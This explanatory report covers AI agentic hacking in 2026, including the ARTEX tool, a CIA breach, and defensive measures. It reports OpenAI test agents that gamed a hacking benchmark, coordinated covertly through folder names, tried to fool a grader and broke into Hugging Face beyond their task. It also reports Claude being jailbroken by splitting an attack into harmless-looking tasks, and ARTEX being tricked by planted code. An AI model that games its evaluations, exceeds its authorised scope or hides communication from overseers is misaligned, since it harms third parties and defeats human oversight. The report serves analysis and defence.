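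Separate government networks also depend on encryption to protect traffic that crosses shared lines between buildings and countries. On 2 December the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, AsiaOne reports, although a joint statement with other US officials described the risk as not immediate and widespread. If AI broke the encryption that protects classified traffic, the consequences would be far worse than those of the November breach. ARTEX does not contribute to this risk, because it runs existing hacking tools and does not search for new mathematics.

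AI may already have disrupted a classified network without any attacker. NSA employees use the system that failed on 17 November to share classified information, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Price and Claman's *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (2026) reports that Clayton blamed security patches that fix a flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites. The NSA described a temporary decline in performance during scheduled maintenance and did not name PHP as the cause, according to EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026). If Clayton is right, a classified network went down because it runs some of the same software as other networks and needed the same urgent patches. As AI finds more flaws, the people who maintain separated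 networks will have to install more of these patches, even if no ARTEX agent ever reaches those networks.

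## Are the people behind the tools still the real threat?

*Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* ("Cyberattacks", 2026), an article on the Greek news site ENIKOS, argues that the real danger online comes from people and not from AI. It says that people can now aim very capable software at one another, at a speed and scale that ordinary defences struggle to withstand, and that worrying about science-fiction machines with goals of their own distracts from this. The article appeared on 21 November, three days before the CIA breach became public, so it covers the ARTEX tool, the FBI's warning about it and AI hacking in general, but not the breach.

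ENIKOS credits The Washington Post with much of this reasoning. The Post piece is commentary, since RealClearPolitics' *The Real Cyberthreat Is Rogue Humans, Not Rogue AI* (2026) links to it in the newspaper's opinion section. RealClearPolitics lists no author for it, although it names the writers of other Post articles on the same page. The piece may be an unsigned editorial, but a missing name on another site's list doesn't prove that.

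Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, had told readers six weeks earlier to worry about the humans behind the bots. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, drew a different lesson from that summer's reports of rogue agents. The Nation summed up that lesson as "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "real". A person can be behind an attack because they wanted it, had the skill to carry it out, decided what to do as it unfolded, or left open the weakness that made it possible. The two cases ENIKOS relies on, a ransom attack on an unnamed company and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, support different answers.

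### Fourteen minutes at an unnamed company

David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker who helps companies respond to breaches, described the ransom attack on CNN. According to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026), he said more than 30 types of AI agent probed a customer's systems and used valid credentials. They got past two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity many sites request after a password, through a flaw in how the company's application handled it. They then stole a large amount of data and used ransomware to encrypt all the company's files. The attack took 14 minutes. ENIKOS and International Business Times UK's *Living on Borrowed Time* (2026) both report more than 30 agents, which could belong to far fewer than 30 types.

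Nobody has independently verified the account, and the company and the flaw remain secret. Kennedy was working on the breach himself, so he was well placed to know what happened, but he also earns money from companies that fear such attacks.

If he is right, the case supports ENIKOS on motive, since only people have a use for a ransom. It is less clear how much of the work people did. The attackers had valid credentials, and the 14 minutes may not include the time they spent getting those credentials.

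The company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, until its systems produced errors and restarted. An attacker who took 19 times as long would still have finished before then. If the encryption caused the errors, a slower attacker who encrypted last might have gone unnoticed for even longer. Nobody was watching closely enough for the attacker's speed to matter, so the case is a poor example of AI speed defeating a defence.

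### The break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the best independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

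OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into target software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. But the test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

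OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. One agent discovered that it could create folders there and that other agents could read the folder names, so it created a folder with a request for help as its name. About 1,200 agents eventually used folder names as a message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without using the specified flaw. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that a grading program would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent that submitted its calculated flag would have passed.

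The attack on Hugging Face grew out of attempts to fool this imaginary grader. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it uploaded a malicious data set that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated files, and another agent then became able to run commands on the company's machines. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the grading worked. Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

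ENIKOS describes the incident fairly, explaining that researchers told their models to find and exploit flaws and that the models behaved in ways the researchers had neither foreseen nor authorised. It is harder to accept its conclusion that, in both cases, the machines pursued goals that people had set for them.

That is true at Hugging Face only in a very loose sense. OpenAI's researchers wanted to measure hacking skill, and the agents were trying to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues describe some agents that abandoned even that goal and ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents cheat.

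The agents also gave one another orders. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total on the board while it was active. An agent that attacked Hugging Face might therefore have been following an instruction that no person wrote. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but over 90 per cent of those already active on the board joined in.

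The investigators who reported these findings relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that the agents made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was lost apart from the removals they flag.

People did contribute to the break-in. OpenAI already had a warning from two earlier incidents. In late June an agent gained administrator access to the shared software store, and on 4 July heavy agent traffic caused an outage there. The company paused some tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. It had also deliberately turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests to one of the two models involved, though that model accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents.

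OpenAI is responsible for the attack in roughly the way a chemical company is responsible for a leak. OpenAI's staff made choices that let the attack happen, but nobody there wanted it.

### Who wanted the attack?

ENIKOS is right about intent in the known ARTEX attacks. ARTEX does nothing until an operator gives it a target and an objective, so each attack began with a person who chose to use it. The Hugging Face break-in shows that not every attack by AI agents begins that way.

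Long before AI agents existed, software caused harm that its author did not intend. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins recalls one case in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that infected about a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. Morris said he had not meant to do damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to gain unauthorised access.

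Morris's worm, though, followed its code, and the damage came from his misjudging how fast it would spread. The OpenAI agents picked Hugging Face as a target themselves and worked out how to get in. Their instructions never mentioned the company, so even a very careful reading would not have revealed that it was in danger.

### Who had the skill?

People supply less of the skill behind intrusions than they used to. RAND, a US research organisation, has measured part of this change. In one study, people attempting hacking tasks generally struggled even with AI help, and any benefit from the AI was too small to distinguish from chance. In a later paper, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans and concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes hacking capabilities much more widely available than 2025 language models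 did, even to people without special expertise.

This is probably because the person has less to do. Someone who asks a chatbot for help must still understand the answer, run the right program and recognise what went wrong, whereas an agent does those things itself. Test challenges may still overstate what agents can do, because a real network can have staff who notice an intruder and respond.

This change weakens the ENIKOS argument even when all the intent comes from people. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 people would like to break into government networks and 200 of them know how. If a new tool enables 2,000 of them to do it, there are ten times as many capable attackers, though nobody's intentions have changed. A person would still be behind every attack, but the tool would be the reason for the additional attacks.

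Experienced hackers still matter, because they are probably better than novices at choosing valuable targets and staying hidden once inside.

### Who decided what to do next?

Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese state-sponsored group is a useful benchmark because the company could see what the group had asked its Claude models to do. The group got Claude to do the work by presenting it as defensive testing for a legitimate security company and splitting it into small tasks that each looked harmless. The group attacked about 30 targets and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. People also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included credentials that did not work.

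The percentage drew alarm and scepticism, according to Learning Library's *AI‑Driven Hacks*, a machine-written summary of a panel discussion. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reported that analysts were calling the change a shift "from assistance to agency". But the share of the work done by agents is a poor measure of who is in charge. In a hypothetical attack with 100 steps, agents might carry out 95 while a person carries out the other five: naming the victim, approving the break-in, choosing which server to enter next, selecting the files and ordering their removal. The person would still have made nearly every decision that determined who was harmed and how.

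Reports from 2026 suggest that people now make fewer of the small decisions in an intrusion. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told SiliconANGLE that an AI agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes during an intrusion by a group called VAULT PANDA. That is about one every three seconds, too fast for a person to read each result and approve the next command. Meyers said his team watched the agent "learn in real time". The operator could still have approved the overall plan or stopped the agent at any moment.

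*Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 such adversaries in 30 days. The figure shows that the practice was spreading by September, but not how much of the work each operator left to the agents.

In August, the host of *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, introduced what may be the first documented case of a language model carrying out a ransomware attack from start to finish. He still described the model as acting on behalf of a "threat actor", the industry's term for an attacker. Even if the model handled every stage, a person stood to collect the money.

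Attacks that run without supervision are much older than AI agents. Hutchins points to SQL Slammer, a worm that infected almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes in 2003. But Slammer used the same exploit on every machine. Unlike ARTEX, it could not read an error message and try something else, so its author had made all the important choices before releasing it.

A tool that makes its own choices can make bad ones. *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the Danish security company Baldur. Its researchers created a web address that seemed to belong to the company but led to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. ARTEX found the address and began attacking the machine it was running on.

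The researchers then left comments in their website's code that seemed to reveal secret keys. The comments led to a script that would give the researchers remote control of ARTEX's machine. At first, the model treated this as a possible trap. When the researchers added false error messages that made the script tedious to inspect, the model ran it without checking.

Baldur's researchers designed the test to trick ARTEX, and an attentive operator might have stepped in. But no operator would have approved either decision. A person who "directs" ARTEX may therefore do no more than type a goal and leave the agents to pursue it. ENIKOS's claim holds for the choice of goal but is much weaker for what happens afterwards.

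### Who left the weakness open?

People left a weakness open in both of ENIKOS's cases. The weakness at Kennedy's unnamed customer was faulty handling of two-factor authentication. At Hugging Face, somebody had left working credentials on the public internet, and the agents then used a flaw in how the servers handled data sets. The known ARTEX attacks also rely mostly on old passwords, exposed secrets and badly written web applications.

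Leaving a password in public is an obvious mistake, but a competent engineer could easily have missed the weakness that the malicious data set exploited. The data set seems to have used a feature of HDF5, a common scientific file format, that lets one file refer to data stored in another. An agent discovered the danger while looking for something else.

The people who leave weaknesses unfixed are also not the "rogue humans" of the headline. They may be short of staff, or responsible for software someone else wrote years ago. Their part in these attacks is a good reason to improve security, but weak evidence that the attackers matter more than their tools.

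### Is fear of runaway machines a distraction?

Even if people cause most attacks today, worrying about uncontrolled agents is a distraction only if it takes money or attention from defending against people. The same precaution often helps with both. For example, replacing an exposed password protects an organisation from a criminal running ARTEX and from a laboratory's agents that have strayed from their task.

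*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes security experts who think that familiar controls and policy choices can largely contain the danger from AI agents. Researchers interviewed for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) were less confident, and said that better security controls alone will not prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the break-in was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". This was her personal opinion, but she had read far more of the evidence than most commentators.

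The experts and the researchers could both be right, because controls that contain today's agents may not contain stronger ones. For a government agency deciding what to fix this month, ENIKOS has the better argument, because the known attackers are people using tools like ARTEX. Its argument is much weaker as advice to an AI company, whose own agents have already attacked an outsider without being asked.

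The distinction also affects how governments respond. They can threaten a spy or a criminal with arrest, sanctions or retaliation. Those threats would not have deterred the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's staff never ordered it. Only supervising the agents better, or not running the test, would have prevented it.

### Testing the argument on the CIA breach

If officials are right that China-linked hackers used ARTEX against the spy agencies' open-source intelligence system, a person chose to start the attack. That fits the ENIKOS argument, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to enter this particular system. The operator may have named the CIA as the target, or may have told ARTEX to look for weak login pages across hundreds of government addresses and learned only afterwards which system the agents had chosen and entered.

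The agents could conceivably also have gone beyond what the operator asked. For example, an agent might try a password taken from a supplier on a system that nobody had listed as a target, and the password might work. No official has suggested that this happened.

The hackers' ARTEX records, if investigators can recover them, would help most in choosing between these possibilities, because they should include the objective the operator typed.

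The agencies' own logs and maintenance records may show who left the weakness open, so investigators may not need the hackers' records. Officials could disclose who left it open without revealing how they traced the hackers, but so far they have not.

Even a complete account of this one breach could not test the argument's claims about how often AI agents exceed their instructions, whether the public worries too much about runaway machines, or whether ARTEX has increased the number of people attacking government systems. To test the last claim, researchers would need data on many attackers, including those who would have given up without the tool.

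## What can defenders do against intrusions of this kind?

Officials have not disclosed how the hackers entered the spy agencies' system, so nobody outside the investigation can say which defence would have stopped them. The evidence for each defence comes from other attacks, in which investigators could see where AI agents got through and failed. Nobody has published a comparison of similar organisations with and without a particular defence.

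CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the alert of 30 November, mostly repeats familiar advice because CISA, like Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, thinks attackers are carrying out familiar attacks faster. If that is right, organisations have less time to put the old defences in place and can safely leave fewer gaps in them.

### Closing the ways in

Installing fixes promptly removes known vulnerabilities before agents find them. In September, FBI officials urged organisations to patch continuously rather than quarterly, starting with the riskiest flaws (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*).

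Patching does not help with mistakes in an organisation's own code. For those, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck recommends giving every internet-facing application a named owner and regularly testing its logins and permissions (Todd, *FBI ARTEX Alert*).

For forgotten systems, the FBI advises organisations to list everything they have on the internet and expose as little of it as possible. This blocks the first stage of an attack, because an attacker's AI agents can't probe machines that aren't exposed. However, the people who write the list may leave out a system they have forgotten. The FBI therefore also recommends automated testing, in which an organisation uses software to look for weak points in its own network before an attacker's agents do.

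Stronger login methods protect against stolen and guessed passwords. CISA recommends "phishing-resistant" ones, such as a physical security key that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful.

The ConnectWise attack shows a limit of that protection. Todd reports that Storm-0940 tried to guess passwords at eight organisations between 10 and 14 October and failed, though it is unclear whether strong passwords or a second login check stopped it. The next day the group turned to the stolen ConnectWise application credentials. Customers had already approved those applications, and no person had to sign in, so giving every employee a security key would not have helped.

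The FBI's remedy for stolen application credentials is to replace permanent ones with tokens that expire quickly and allow only a specific task. A token that lasts an hour is useless to someone who finds it in old code a month later. But an intruder who steals the key that signs the tokens can make new ones, as hackers did in the 2023 theft of State Department email.

Organisations can also cancel their accounts with suppliers they no longer use. According to Ghandour, ARTEX found a password at the security company Barracuda for an outside service that nobody had cancelled, and used it to gather data. Cancelling the account would have blocked that access with almost no effort, which makes this one of the better-supported measures.

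### The price of faster patching

In the two weeks before the CIA breach became public, outages hit Microsoft 365, Chase bank, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA's classified network. According to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-discovered flaws had temporarily overwhelmed systems. That account comes from three anonymous people who spoke to The Washington Sun. Most of the affected organisations did blame system upgrades that went wrong, and none called its outage an attack.

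Secretary of State Marco Rubio said publicly that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption", according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times. The article also reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated attack testing, said emergency patches often skip full testing and change components "that everything else depends on".

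Patching probably contributed to several of the outages, given how much officials, banks and outside experts agree on. But banks also have a reason to blame rushed patches, which make an outage look like the result of diligence. John Cosgrove, a security consultant, partly blames the banks, which he thinks focused on short-term savings from AI and built up technical problems that left them unable to keep pace with the changes. The author Nicole Perlroth expects worse, and calls the outages "just the opening chapter" of a "vulnpocalypse" (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*).

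Organisations can reduce the danger by rushing only the most important patches. Researchers and companies disclosed about 100,000 software flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent, according to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 patches to install each month. A rushed patch has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an outage, and a fully tested one has a 0.01 per cent chance. (The figures are invented.)

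expected outages = patches × chance that each causes an outage

The agency should expect one outage a month if it rushes all 1,000 patches, but only about one every eight or nine months if it rushes the 20 most urgent and tests the other 980.

However, the 980 flaws stay open during testing, and an AI agent may exploit one that no attacker has used before. The FBI advises prioritizing weaknesses on a path to critical systems, even when their severity scores are low. This is harder than sorting by severity because it requires knowing how the agency's systems connect.

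Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers, because it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. The November outages suggest that many organisations can now find flaws faster than they can safely fix them.

### Catching a noisy intruder

According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the alert, CISA asks organisations to watch for bursts of activity, security tools that suddenly switch off and outgoing connections a system doesn't normally make. CISA also advises keeping logs where an intruder can't alter them. These measures address the middle of an attack, when agents are already testing logins or exploring the network.

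Lists of attackers' addresses are less reliable. The FBI published about 100 internet addresses on 5 December and warned that harmless services might now be using some of them. The security company ReversingLabs studied 184 copies of ARTEX and found agents replacing blocked addresses within minutes, according to The Hacker News. ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so defenders can't find the program on a victim's machine. They can still use the published lists to search old logs, which record the addresses attackers used at the time even if they have since switched.

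Behaviour is harder to disguise. Login attempts exactly one second apart, for example, suggest automation. A programmer could easily vary the gaps, but slowing ARTEX to human speed would remove much of the reason for using it.

Defenders need to monitor application logins separately, because Microsoft's system records them apart from employees' logins. A team that watched only employees' logins could have missed the ConnectWise intruders. Hogue-Spears suggests raising an alert when a supplier's application signs in from somewhere the supplier doesn't normally operate.

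An unexpected bill from an AI company can also be a sign of an intrusion, since some attackers run their agents on stolen API keys. The FBI asks victims to report unusual AI usage and charges.

Detection helps only if it leads to action in time. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said autonomous attacks create a lot of suspicious activity, but a thief may only need to finish before anyone intervenes. He also said some incident response firms were turning away cases because they lacked staff. An organisation that plans to call for help after an alarm may therefore have to wait.

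### Containment in hours

Containment means stopping an intruder who is already inside, usually by cancelling stolen credentials and disconnecting machines. Cisco Talos warns that AI intrusion tools can move too fast for people to identify, assess and interrupt an attack. The FBI advises automating the first containment steps and having staff review them afterwards.

Approval procedures can use up most of the available time. In a hypothetical case, agents need 2 hours 50 minutes to gain privileged access. An alarm sounds after 20 minutes, and an analyst takes 40 minutes to decide that it is real. If the analyst can disconnect the machine at once, the agency has 1 hour 50 minutes to spare. If a manager has to approve the disconnection and that takes another three hours, the agents gain access more than an hour before the approval arrives.

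The best evidence for automatic defences is the FBI's case in which security software kept ARTEX agents away from the victim's domain controllers. But agents have also searched for unprotected machines, so if an organisation protects 95 per cent of its machines, they may find and attack the other 5 per cent.

Automatic containment also disrupts legitimate work. Suppose an agency has 300 alarms a year and three are real. If each of the 297 false alarms disconnects one laptop for half an hour, the agency loses about 150 hours of work, which is tolerable. If each one shuts down the main login server, the agency will soon turn automatic containment off. An attacker could also trigger alarms on purpose to lock out the staff. It therefore makes sense to automate small, reversible steps and leave drastic ones to people, even though this slows the response somewhat.

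Hasty clean-up can also destroy evidence. The FBI advised ConnectWise customers to keep the affected connections disabled but not to start by deleting the applications, because investigators might need their settings.

The agencies could also limit what an intruder can steal from an open-source intelligence system by storing less in it. If they deleted analysts' searches after 30 days, an intruder who got in for an hour couldn't copy a year of them. But analysts would lose a useful record of their work, and investigators would have less to examine after a breach.

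### Turning ARTEX's flaws against it

ARTEX has serious security flaws. In laboratory tests published in late November, two security teams made it run code they had planted on the systems it was attacking, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026). One team was Baldur, the Danish company whose researchers tricked ARTEX with false error messages in a single documented run.

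NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, ran more tests of the idea. It built decoy web services and pointed unmodified copies of ARTEX at them. The agents ran the planted code in 33 of 36 attempts with the first six decoys, once within 27 seconds, and in all eight attempts with a seventh. The code ran inside the container (a walled-off software environment) that holds the operator's passwords and keys.

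The agents followed none of the eight prompts NebuSec planted with direct instructions for them. But they were vulnerable when the harmful code was part of a normal hacking task, such as loading a backup they had found.

A third team, Café Security Research, read ARTEX's source code and found that it skips the approval step for every agent. ARTEX also applies its limits on permitted targets only to its own records, not to the commands that agents run. This endangers honest testers too, because their agents could stray onto systems they have no permission to attack.

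The safest way for defenders to use these findings is to set up decoys, such as a fake supplier portal. No employee has a reason to log in to one, so any visitor who tries is suspicious, and if the attacker's AI agents spend an hour on it, they have an hour less for real systems. Decoys work even if they run no code on the attacker's machine.

Breaking into ARTEX could reveal far more, including the operator's goal and other victims. But US law generally forbids private companies from entering other people's computers without permission, even to pursue a thief. The machine running ARTEX may also belong to a legitimate tester, or to an innocent company that the attacker hacked earlier. Police and intelligence agencies have more freedom, and the flaws in ARTEX could help them identify the attacker.

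The method may not last, because programmers who maintain copies of ARTEX can now repair the flaws. NebuSec also chose its own six scenarios and two AI models, so its result of 33 out of 36 doesn't predict how often decoys would work against real attackers. Neither team showed that it could get out of the container to the machine beneath.

Defenders' own AI agents can have similar weaknesses. Talos recommends AI for faster response, but the FBI warns that attackers can hide instructions in emails, invoices and customer requests that an organisation's AI tools read. The FBI advises not letting these tools make payments or change records or settings without human approval. An agent that contains intrusions needs some power to change settings, so it is hard to follow both pieces of advice. One option is to have fixed rules disconnect a machine and use the AI only to explain the alarm to an analyst.

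### Could anyone stop the tools or the models at their source?

When Li Puhua withdrew ARTEX, an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks, The Hacker News reports. Li's withdrawal didn't stop the tool from spreading, but GitHub was still carrying copies nearly seven weeks later, so this doesn't show that removal by the hosting site would also fail. Removing those copies would probably inconvenience beginners most.

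Attackers have long misused testing tools such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*). Cobalt Strike offers an encouraging sign that action can still help after misuse is widespread. In 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft and Fortra, which makes Cobalt Strike, to disrupt servers running pirated copies used by criminals. Fortra later said that the number of unauthorised copies it saw had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. But the companies relied partly on copyright, and Li gave ARTEX away, so nobody has the same legal claim against its users.

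AI companies can close the accounts of attackers who use their models, and their records may help them warn victims. This would probably affect ARTEX only modestly, because most known attackers use cheap Chinese models with few visible safeguards. If an attacker uses a stolen key, closing the account may cut off its rightful owner while the attacker switches to another key.

Ghandour expects alarm about AI hacking to lead to calls for bans on "hacking tools", and opposes such bans. Attackers would keep the tools they already have, while researchers who look for and report flaws might stop. In South-West Asia and North Africa, where SMEX works, governments already use vague cybercrime laws to prosecute journalists and human rights defenders. Ghandour also opposes restrictions on open AI models because defenders in the region depend on them. ENIKOS also raises the concern that restrictions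 would weaken defenders.

The objection is convincing for ARTEX and the models that attackers have already downloaded. It is less convincing for future models, because a company can still decide who gets a more capable model that it has not yet released. Defenders would lose something if the company withheld the model, but attackers would not already have a copy. Restricting access could therefore give defenders time to fix their systems, provided that no rival released a similar model soon afterwards.

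Ghandour's own proposals are more practical for now. AI companies would detect and cut off abuse and publish their findings, and the law would protect researchers who report flaws in good faith. Neither measure would stop a group that runs a downloaded model, but both would help defenders at little cost.

### The US response since 24 November

The measures the US government has announced since the breach became public are mostly advice. CISA wrote its alert with Canada's cyber agency, and Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar warnings (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*). On 1 December FBI director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a six-step approach meant to help organisations prepare for intrusions, respond faster and report them more easily (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Four days later the FBI issued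 its notice with the attackers' addresses.

*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data analysis company Palantir, as CISA's permanent director, according to Nextgov. The Senate would still have to confirm him, and a new director alone would not replace the staff that CISA has lost.

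CISA can go beyond advice and issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, and in its alert it cites one on patching the riskiest flaws first. But these directives exempt national security systems and certain systems run by intelligence agencies, so the patching directive may not apply to the system the hackers entered. In the coverage cited here, ODNI, the CIA and the NGA announced no changes of their own.
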